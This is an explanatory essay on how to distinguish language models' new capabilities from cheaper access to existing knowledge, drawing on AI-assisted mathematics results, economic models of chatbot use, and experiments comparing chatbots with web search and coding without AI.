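# Distinguishing new capabilities from cheaper access to existing knowledge in language models

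## What separates cheaper access from a new capability

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text a user supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that people use through conversation, and many can also search the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A language model can help a person in two ways. It can reduce the time and effort needed to get existing information, much as search engines did for people who had relied on libraries. It can also enable the person to do a task that they, and sometimes anyone, could not do before. A better test score or a solved problem can come from either kind of help, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

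The difference matters partly because it affects what the technology is worth. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economist Noah Smith points out that AI models now settle famous open problems in mathematics while jobs and daily routines look much as they did. A new proof may be worth little to most people, but cutting a lookup from forty minutes to two may be worth a lot if enough people do it every day.

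The risk a model adds also depends on what people could do without it. Suppose a model answers questions about growing a dangerous virus. Blocking the model delays a determined novice by an afternoon if they could have found the answers on the web in that time, but it may stop the attempt if they would have failed without the model.

Confusing cheaper access with new capability also distorts estimates of how fast models are improving. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and a public website tracks which remain open. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly through an advanced form of literature search that found published proofs people had lost track of. The fuller passage, reprinted by Human Progress, adds that in many other cases models combined existing theorems,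 and that in at least two a model built an original proof with little human input. Treating the total as a hundred new theorems would greatly overstate what models could do that winter, but the total does include those original proofs, which mattered most for predicting what came next.

### Where a model's answers come from

Training starts from a large collection of text. A program splits the text into short units called tokens, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. (Formally, it increases the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities over the whole collection.) The result is a base model, which developers train further on ratings from human judges and, increasingly, on automatic checks of whether an answer is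 right.

A language model can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, but there is far too much text to store it all that way, so it mostly retains patterns. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) describes the mechanism as smoothing, in which the model treats different-looking contexts as similar and so can respond sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its training text. Smoothing also loses detail. Henry Farrell and Shalizi add in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that training for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and that there may be no sign when a model encounters one.

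Large models are also expensive to train, so developers update them only at long intervals, and a model's parameters hold nothing about events after its last update. To supply newer information, the software around the model can send a query to a search engine and add the returned pages to the model's input. A correct answer can therefore come from a passage stored in the parameters, a page just fetched, or steps the model worked out, and the text may look the same in each case.

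Contamination means that a test's answer, or most of it, appears in the training text or in anything the model can look up. A closed-book test, in which the model cannot search the web or any other outside source, prevents lookup, but the model may still have learned the answer in training. One remedy is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a challenge for AI systems, chose ten problems that people had already solved in private, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. A model might still solve such problems by routine use of textbook methods, so the organizers also looked for ones that needed more than "a mash-up of standard techniques", in the words of Scientific American.

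### Three kinds of gain

"Cheaper" and "new" are too vague to sort cases with. Four amounts of time, money or effort make them more precise: what a particular user needs to do the task without the model, what the same user needs with the model, the most that user can spend (the budget), and the least that anyone would have needed without the model. The names that follow are working definitions, not standard terms in the literature.

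- A cost saving is a gain on a task the user could already do. The old cost was within the budget, and the new cost is lower.
- A gain is new to the user when the old cost was above the budget and the new cost is within it, though other people could do the task or the answer was on record.
- A result is new to the world when no person or source had it before, so that nobody could have looked it up. The lowest cost for anyone is then a cost of discovery, which nobody had yet paid.

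Suppose a user has two hours to spare. Looking up a rule in the tax code would take her 40 minutes of searching, but takes 2 minutes with a model. She also wants a small program to sort her business records. She has never written code and would need 60 hours to learn enough, but with the model she has the program working in 90 minutes. Finally, she asks the model to prove a mathematical statement that nobody has ever proved, and it produces a proof.

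The model saves her 38 minutes on the tax question. The program is new to her, although any competent programmer could have written it. The proof is new to the world, so no search would have found it. Without the model, she finishes one of the three jobs in her two hours. If she can finish each job within two hours with the model, her score on a test that gives one point per job rises by the same amount for the program as for the proof.

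The amount of time a model saves is a poor guide to whether it gives someone a new capability. The model made the lookup 20 times faster and the program 40 times faster, which is not a dramatic difference. But without the model, only the lookup fit within the woman's two-hour budget. If she had two free weeks, she could finish the program unaided, and the model would only save her time. If she had half an hour, even the tax lookup would be a new capability for her. Whether a model "provides new capabilities" therefore depends on who its users are, how much time they have and what other help they can get.

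Researchers therefore usually measure such gains in experiments with human participants. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than a comparison group does without it. The measured uplift depends heavily on what resources the comparison group may use. Even a search engine would produce very large uplift if the comparison group had no resources at all.

The time and money a task takes with the model also vary. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems in December 2025, made little progress when they told the model a problem was unsolved. They got further when they made the problem sound easier than it was. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or light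 training. Better elicitation doesn't add to the model's underlying ability, but it can still bring a task within a user's budget.

### Library, market or discoverer

In an influential paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, like print and search, let people use information that others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents in the making. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing indirectly on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants.

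They also compare the models to markets, and so do not treat them as only a way to look things up. A price summarizes the circumstances of many buyers and sellers in one usable number, but loses most of the detail. They argue that large models similarly reorganize what they summarize, and might even reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual could see.

The doubt about novelty comes from a related argument by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik. According to Farrell's summary in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), they argue that language models face sharp limits on useful innovation because they have no direct contact with the world, only with text that people wrote about it. Shalizi made a similar point in the March 2026 talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, using the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence,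 which is live and belongs to individuals, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in writing and convention. Shalizi held that models give access to intellect, and that the "genuinely novel" is among the things they serve badly.

Events later in 2026 weakened that doubt. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof was not in any library. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge had worked with the company's model Claude and published a 17-million-line version the same day in Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which a computer verifies every step. Months earlier, a mathematician had written in *When machines do math* (The Indian Express, 2026) that they had once assumed language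 models could only retrieve what was in documents, an assumption that "has not aged well".

Shalizi and Farrell's *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026) responds directly to the mathematical results. It describes written knowledge as a mansion with many wings, of which a model holds a simplified floor plan. On this account, an AI agent (a model that can issue commands to other programs and read what comes back) combines ideas from distant rooms, then checks in Lean whether the combination holds. This is a sensible account of where the raw material comes from, but it also concedes much of the argument about limits. Lean checks whether a proof works, which is roughly the contact that Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik said was missing, and its result is not just more human writing about mathematics. The original doubt holds up better in fields where the check is a slow laboratory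 experiment. But "cultural technology" has become a claim about what models are made from, and it no longer gives much reason to expect that they will produce nothing new.

*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) uses cost to distinguish cheaper access from a new capability. Suppose a lawyer, a doctor and a programmer can each do the tasks in their own specialty at a lower cost than the other two. A knowledge-sharing model does every task at the cost of whoever is best at it, so the doctor can get a contract question answered about as cheaply as the lawyer could answer it. A knowledge-creating model does some tasks at a lower cost than any of the three.

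Cunningham ties the difference to training. A model that learns from human judgments can reach the limits of human expertise but will rarely pass them. A model that learns from whether the code runs or the proof checks has no such ceiling. The two also respond differently to extra computing. One query is enough to learn what an expert would think, and the tenth adds little, whereas on an unsolved problem it can be worth spending billions of tokens. (Cunningham also derives predictions about who will use chatbots most.)

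A small economic model shows why the distinction matters for benefit. Everyone in it has one unit of labor and knows some recipes for making a single good, and whoever knows the best recipe can hire all the others. Suppose there are 101 people, the best recipe takes one unit of labor per item, and the second-best takes two. Total output is 101 items. The owner of the best recipe pays the 100 others half an item each, which is what they could earn from the next-best employer, and keeps a profit of 50. If everyone learns the best recipe, output is still 101, but the profit disappears and each person gets an equal share. If someone invents a recipe that needs only half a unit of labor per item, output doubles to 202.

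The contrast is oversimplified because it assumes the best producer can hire everybody. Cunningham notes that people mostly use chatbots to get knowledge they apply to their own labor, such as medical information they act on themselves. In that case, spreading the best recipe raises total output because many people were working with worse ones.

Cunningham's two categories do not quite match the three kinds of gain. Knowledge-sharing covers both cost savings and gains that are new to the user, because the picture does not include a budget. A model can also do a familiar job for less than the lowest human cost without producing anything that nobody had before.

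Another reply to "it only recombines what exists" is that recombination can itself produce new knowledge. The blogger Andy Masley asked Claude how many slices of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would pay for renovating the city's Union Station. The answer was roughly half a billion. Probably nobody had held this justified true belief before, so it counts as new knowledge on a standard philosophical definition. Masley suggests that skeptics really mean new concepts. It is hard to imagine, for example, a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text hinted at them.

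The toast example refutes the claim that a program trained on old text cannot produce new truths. But it is almost no evidence of a new capability, as Masley acknowledges, because two Google searches would have been enough to get the figure. The figure was strictly new to the world, but only because nobody had spent the few minutes needed to find it. Since newness alone can be so easy to achieve, a new result counts for more the more time and effort the best-placed person would have needed to get it.

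### Why there is no sharp line

Cunningham says outright that the two types of model lie on a continuum, and there are two separate reasons to agree.

A large enough saving in time can amount to a new capability. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). Saha got the work done sooner, but a colleague who never has weeks to spare could not otherwise have done it at all. The same can happen at the frontier of knowledge, where some problems stay open mainly because few qualified people have found time for them. The mathematician Daniel Litt remarks that algebraic and arithmetic geometry have so few specialists that arguably every problem gets too little attention, and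 that AI systems working through whole lists of problems vastly expand the attention available.

The other reason is that most new results reuse old methods. Litt's remark comes from a collection of comments on the best-documented example, Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Place n points on a flat surface and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős used a square grid to get a number of pairs that grows very slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better: for large n, the count should stay below n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero, however small. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model showed that this is false. (In a version that mathematicians later simplified, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is absurdly small and still enough.)

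Most of the ideas in the proof were already known. Erdős's grid points correspond to a simple number system, the Gaussian integers, and he used more and more primes within that system. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. Theorems already in the literature guarantee that infinitely many suitable systems exist. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, attributes the 80-year delay to several unlikely conditions: a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think the old grid worth generalizing, and know the relevant number theory well.

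Other contributors' comments suggest that the proof took more than very good library work, though it could look like that. Will Sawin shows that the natural generalization, which uses any single larger number system, only gives Erdős's old bound again, so the calculation gives no reason to try an ever-growing sequence of number systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample without success. Arul Shankar concludes from the proof that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas".

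Timothy Gowers proposes a common scale for such judgments, based on the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints are written as k binary digits, an expert without them could in principle try all 2ᵏ possible sets, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hints. Ten digits give about a thousand sets to try, and forty give about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample", and a later one, which Sawin supplied, would be to try number systems of increasing degree. For ingredients already in print, "look it up" would be enough. Gowers guesses that the whole list for the unit distance problem is fairly short, and that the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a neighboring Erdős problem would be quite a bit longer.

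Nobody has computed such a number for a real proof, and Gowers calls the comparison wild speculation. He also concedes that a surprising hint should count for more than its length, since he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. The idea is still useful because it puts results on a continuous scale, from pure lookups, where "look it up" is the only hint anyone needs, to progressively harder results. It also reconciles Gowers's view with Shankar's, since a hint can be short even if nobody thought of it for 80 years.

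New results can also be cheap. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per solved problem was about eleven times that. One of the most striking papers, which used a different procedure and probably far more computing, ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function across a wide region where nobody had managed it before, some weeks ahead of the full Riemann hypothesis. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. So neither a low price nor the use of existing methods shows that a result could have been looked up.

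Researchers have to check case by case, and they use several methods. Some compare people who use a model with people who have only a search engine, or look at whether programmers build things they would not otherwise have built. Others search the literature for an earlier proof, give a model the same problems with and without web access, or test it on material written after its training ended. When someone disputes a discovery, the evidence consists of dates, drafts and prompts. To find out whether further training added a skill, researchers let the base model try many times. To follow progress over the years, they track the length of the tasks models can finish and how much those tasks cost to run.

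## Chatbots as a replacement for web search

Looking something up is the clearest case of cheaper access. The answer is already on a public web page and most people could find it with a search engine, so a chatbot mainly saves them time. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2025) expresses this view of large language models (LLMs) mathematically. The model predicts who will use chatbots and for what, and researchers can compare these predictions with usage records.

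### When a chatbot is worth asking

The simplest version treats each question separately and assumes that a person or chatbot either can or cannot answer it. Let H be the set of questions a user can answer, and C the set a chatbot can answer from its training text. The user consults the chatbot only if the question is in C but not in H. A doctor would not ask about a drug she prescribes every day, which is in H, or where she left her keys, which is outside C. She would ask how much notice her landlord has to give her, which is in C but not in H. The rule assumes she can tell which questions the chatbot can answer, and people are not always good at that.

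Cunningham notes that the same rule could describe a search engine, but gives two differences. A chatbot answers at once, while a search engine sends the user to pages they have to skim. A chatbot can also answer a question nobody has answered before, if the answer follows from the answers to related questions. A fuller version of the model accounts for this second difference by breaking questions into parts.

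In that version, a question is a list of features, q = (q₁, …, qₚ), and its true answer is a weighted sum of them, a = w₁q₁ + … + wₚqₚ. The user and the chatbot can't see the weights directly, so each estimates them from some past questions with correct answers. Before they have any answers, both treat each weight as a random draw with mean zero and variance σ².

Suppose a courier charges extra for parcels that go abroad and for parcels that are fragile. Let q₁ be 1 if a parcel goes abroad and 0 otherwise, and let q₂ be 1 if it is fragile and 0 otherwise. (Cunningham uses 1 and −1, but the error formula below works for either.) A customer who has sent fragile parcels within the country knows that the fragile surcharge is $5. For a fragile parcel going abroad (1, 1), she guesses $5, because her best estimate of the unknown surcharge is zero. A chatbot whose training text covers only the $8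 surcharge for going abroad answers $8. If she asks the chatbot and adds the surcharge she knows, she gets the correct total of $13. If the training text has both surcharges on separate pages, the chatbot can work out the total without her, even though no page gives it.

In general, the expected squared error is σ²‖(I − P)q‖², where I is the identity matrix and P projects onto the space that the past questions span. The error grows with the distance between the new question and the nearest combination of old ones. For the customer, the nearest combination to (1, 1) is (0, 1), which is a distance of 1 away, so her expected squared error is σ². Consulting the chatbot helps if q′(I − P_H)P_C q is not zero, that is, if the part of the question she can't work out overlaps with the part the chatbot can. Here the expression equals 1, but it would be 0 if the chatbot, like her, had only the fragile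 surcharge.

In 2025, people mostly used chatbots as advisers and rarely let them act alone. Cunningham suggests that this may be because users often know things about their own situation that are not in any model's training text.

### Do people use chatbots this way?

The model makes several predictions about use:

- People early in their careers should use chatbots more than veterans, because more of the questions they meet are new to them.
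- People should use chatbots relatively more outside their own field, so that doctors ask about law and lawyers ask about medicine.
- Use should be heavier in well-documented domains. Cunningham expects high use among programmers who work in Python, a popular public language, and low use among those who work with a company's private systems.
- Asking the same question again should add little.

The broadest usage data come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had an AI model classify one message from each, so that no researcher read them. By July 2025, around 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Requests for factual information, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, grew from 14% to 24% of messages in a year. The paper calls these requests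 a very close substitute for web search. Another 29% of messages asked for practical guidance tailored to the user, such as a training plan for a particular runner.

The question-answering model covers perhaps half of what people did with ChatGPT. Writing made up another 24%, and about two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied. Cunningham concedes that the model fits poorly when users could easily do a job themselves but find it tedious, such as alphabetizing a list.

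The evidence for the individual predictions is weaker than it might seem. Among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages, which fits the prediction about juniors. But young people adopt many new technologies early, and fewer than a quarter of the messages from users under 26 were about work.

The occupational figures are only limited evidence against the prediction about other people's fields. Technical help made up 37% of work messages in computer jobs and only about 8% in most others, while managers and business staff mostly wanted help with writing, so people at work were asking about their own core tasks. But a programmer meets many unfamiliar questions within programming, and these figures leave out messages unrelated to work, such as a lawyer's question about a rash, which were 73% of the total by June 2025. The prediction about documentation is even harder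 to check, because a category like "computer programming" mixes public languages with private code.

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' requests in political conversations. Many of these requests were for help dealing with public institutions and their paperwork, and a search engine can provide only part of that help.

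### Time and accuracy

To test whether a chatbot saves time over web search, researchers can give people the same questions and different tools. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, for five pairs of cars. Each person used either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The tool could not look anything up, so its figures came from its training data. On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with the model and 92% with search), but a decision took about 1.6 minutes with the model and 3.4 with search.

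For the last pair, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. Accuracy on that pair was 93% with search and 47% with the model. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked a single question about the pair, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and accepted it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all chose correctly. Users had no easy way to tell whether the first answer was right, and so whether asking again would help. The model's users rated it as reliable as the other group rated the search engine. In a follow-up with 120 people, highlighting figures to which the model had assigned a low probability raised accuracy on a task with a similar model error from 26% to between 53% and 58%.

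GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a current chatbot could fetch the manufacturer's page. But other comparisons on well-defined tasks also found that chatbots saved time. In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), participants reported spending about 11 minutes on three search tasks with ChatGPT and 19 with Google. Students in *Rethinking Search* (2025) averaged 19 minutes on academic problems with a GPT model alone and 24 with Google alone. Those who used both took 30 minutes and were the most accurate. *Search in Transition* (2026) found the same order of times on English test questions, with 24 minutes for a chatbot alone, 31 for web search alone and 35 for both. Chatbot users may therefore save some of this time by checking less.

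Chat may not save people time when they don't know exactly what they want. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 people chose an event from a catalog of about 4,000 in New York, with a chance of winning tickets to it. Choosing took an average of 3.6 minutes by chat and 2.8 with ordinary menus and filters, and chat users were less satisfied with their choice. Newer models did no better than an old one. People looking for a particular artist, venue or team valued their choice as highly with chat as with filters. The problems were mainly among people who were browsing. Without a menu, they asked for what they guessed was in the catalog, so they searched too narrowly or for things it didn't have. The study used one company's listings, not the open web, but it shows a problem that Cunningham's rule leaves out, since the rule assumes users already have a question.

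### What people learn

For many purposes a correct answer is enough. Someone who wants to understand a subject needs more, and there the evidence is mixed.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and tested them on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than Google users, although they understood what they had read somewhat better. One would expect this pattern if the chatbot mainly makes existing information easier to reach.

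Larger trials in Britain, with 2,858 people, had similar results (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people's knowledge of the topics they researched rose by almost exactly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or searched the web, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

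In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) looked beyond factual recall by having 194 people research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and then list arguments and explain their own position. Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.8 new arguments and search users with 2.6, and the quality of their reasoning was nearly identical. Neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the research and the search users five and a half. Participants had no target to reach, so the chatbot users' extra time could mean that they were more interested or had longer answers to read.

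*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned from a model's summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun argue that finding sources and putting them together is part of how people learn, and that a summary removes that work. Adding links does not seem to restore it. In a further experiment, which Melumad describes in ScienceAlert, a chatbot supplied live web links, but people who had read its summary had little motivation to open them.

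A longer study, *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), suggests that people who learn from a chatbot check fewer claims and see fewer real examples. It asked people to learn about nutrition for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI summaries switched off. Google users described checking a claim in 31 of 140 diary entries, and ChatGPT users in 7 of 98. On a final question that involved reading a nutrition label, 95% of the Google group and 57% of the ChatGPT group were right. Some ChatGPT users had complained that they never saw a real label. But only 35 of the 80 people invited finished the study, and the overall difference in test scores (12.9 for Google and 11.6 for ChatGPT) was not statistically significant. The large experiments are better evidence that people can learn less deeply from a chatbot. The two tools seem about equally good for plain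 facts.

### Questions nobody would have asked

All these experiments assign the question or topic, which makes the comparison fair but hides one effect of faster answers. The car buyers needed 3.4 minutes with search and 1.6 with the model, so the experiment records a saving of 1.8 minutes per person. That is correct for someone willing to spend five minutes on the comparison. But someone willing to spend only two minutes would never have searched. With the model, they spend 1.6 minutes more than before and get an answer they would otherwise have gone without, a gain that is new to the user in the terms defined earlier.

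Cunningham expects people to try to answer more questions as answers become easier to get. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT messages increased more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, and that people who had joined early were also sending more. The researchers credit better models and users gradually discovering new uses. But a message to ChatGPT may just replace a Google search, so we can't tell from the growth how many of the questions were new.

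Records of everything people browse could help. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) study browsing outside the laboratory and interpret earlier findings as consistent with a link between language models and wider individual exploration. The nutrition diaries suggest the opposite, since casual browsing appeared in 44% of Google users' entries and 9% of ChatGPT users' entries. However, those participants were assigned a topic. Each day they also had to describe another question they had looked into. Those answers would be more relevant, but the published analysis omits them.

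Asking what people would pay partly avoids the problem. Chatterji and colleagues cite Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. That figure should include the value of answers people would otherwise have done without, but it does not separate that value from the value of time saved or help with writing.

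### Is synthesis still lookup?

Many answers require combining facts from several pages. Cunningham divides answering a factual question into finding the relevant documented facts and inferring the answer from them. Once a model has collected all the facts, it reaches a ceiling that only new facts can raise. In the courier example, if parcels can also need refrigeration and no page gives that surcharge, reading more pages about the other two surcharges will not reveal it.

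That limit still allows for many unpublished answers. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible questions, and ten well-chosen answers are enough to work out all the others. If only those ten were published, most of the chatbot's answers would appear on no page, but anyone could work them out from the ten by hand. In the car comparison, the ratio of cargo space to length may not have been published anywhere, but people with a search engine found the measurements and did the division in a few minutes, so it is reasonable to call that lookup.

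This model leaves out the effort of combining facts, which varies enormously. The unit distance conjecture, for example, stood for 80 years before it was disproved. So whether a synthesis counts as lookup depends on how hard the facts are to combine. A coach could write a runner's training plan in about an hour, but a specialist might need months to carefully synthesize 300 clinical trials, so most people who would like to read such a synthesis can't get one. If a language model produced it in an afternoon, the result would be new to those users, and perhaps new to the world if no specialist had done the work.

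A synthesis of 300 trials would also be much harder to check than a single fact. A user can verify a fact by opening the page it came from, but verifying the synthesis means repeating much of the work. In the car experiment, most people who asked only once missed an error in a single measurement.

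## Programming: looking up documentation and building what would not have been built

Code is easier to check than a synthesis of clinical trials, because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. Programmers may use a language model to look up how to write a particular command, which a manual already explains, or to build a whole program that nobody on the team would have had time to write.

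### The decline of question sites and manuals

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions for other programmers to answer. The marketing news site PPC Land, using Stack Overflow's own database, reports that the number of new questions per month fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. Most of the fall came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The yearly total fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025. But it had already dropped from 2.18 million in 2016, and users were complaining about hostile moderation long before they could ask a chatbot instead. The count also leaves out people who read old answers without posting.

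*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares Stack Overflow with four similar platforms where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute, to separate the chatbot's effect from the earlier decline in posting. It estimates that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate of about 25% within six months.

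If programmers were using chatbots instead of looking things up, easy questions on well-covered topics should have declined first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mainly about Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The drop in easy questions came almost entirely from topics that already had the most questions on the site, and questions about widely used programming languages changed more than those about rare ones. This supports Cunningham's prediction that people use chatbots most where documentation is plentiful.

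However, these are shares of a total that was falling sharply. If they hold for the whole site, basic questions fell from about 37,000 a month in 2022 to about 200 in December 2025, and advanced ones also fell by almost 90%, from about 17,000 to 1,800. Models had become much better at answering advanced questions by then, but there were also fewer people left on the site to ask.

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed groups of users from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer after the release, while those who had mostly answered questions asked as many as before. More of the second group's questions were about new or emerging topics, on which a model trained earlier would have had little data.

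Documentation lost readers as well. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, reported that traffic to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, although Koren and colleagues show that downloads kept rising. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) report relying less on documentation and learning new programming languages less thoroughly, if at all. Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they turned to AI first instead of Google, Stack Overflow and manuals. They still asked senior colleagues some questions, mostly about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design, most of which a model could not have learned from public text.

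AI agents that write code seldom open reference manuals either. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), pages listing a library's commands made up 1.3% of the agents' uses of documentation, and documents meant for agents made up 60.5%. The models may have already learned the public reference material in training, or they may have read the code itself.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

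These trends show where programmers look things up, but not how much they gain. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in an experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, then took a quiz on the library without AI.

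Half of the participants had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The other 26 were an internet-only group, who could search the web but not use a language model. Everyone had instructions with examples and short explanations of the Trio concepts involved, so the experiment measured what an assistant adds for people who already have a search engine and a decent tutorial.

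The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, at roughly 23 minutes against 25, a difference that could easily be chance. They did clearly worse on the quiz, averaging 50% against 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The median person without the assistant ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the median person with it, so the internet-only group got more practice at fixing them.

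Everyone with the assistant finished both programs, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second, a difference that the average time does not show. With the assistant, those four would probably have finished within the 35-minute limit, which would have been a new capability for them.

An earlier pilot with 20 people suggests that they may have used the assistant mainly for lookup. In the pilot, 90% of the people with the assistant finished in time, compared with 60% of those without it. Screen recordings showed that several people in the second group were stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the instructions for the main study, and the assistant's speed advantage mostly disappeared. The pilot was small, but a few lines of text seem to have replaced much of the assistant's help.

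Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four had it write all the code and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Some others spent as much as 11 of their 35 minutes interacting with the assistant. The groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the people.

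The quiz came right after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last. The people who delegated everything had working programs that they could not explain very well, and they could do the task only with the assistant. That dependence matters more in programming than in most lookup, because someone usually has to repair the program later. Today's agents need much less typing than a 2024 chat window did, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them.

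### Why speed became hard to measure

Most research on AI and programming has measured speed on work that programmers already knew how to do. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96 Google engineers did a complex task about 21% faster with AI, although the margin of error was large.

A year later, a study by the nonprofit METR got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. One possible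 reason for the slowdown is that people who know a project that well have little to look up.

The result is dated, since the tools came from the first half of 2025, but it is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. The developers had just done the work, and on average they were wrong about whether AI had sped it up or slowed it down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% less for the new ones, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

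More developers than before refused to join METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Shen and Tamkin had a related problem in their first pilot, where 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

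This can make a trial badly understate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, so AI halves the time. If she submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will record a fall from 40 hours to 36, or 10%.

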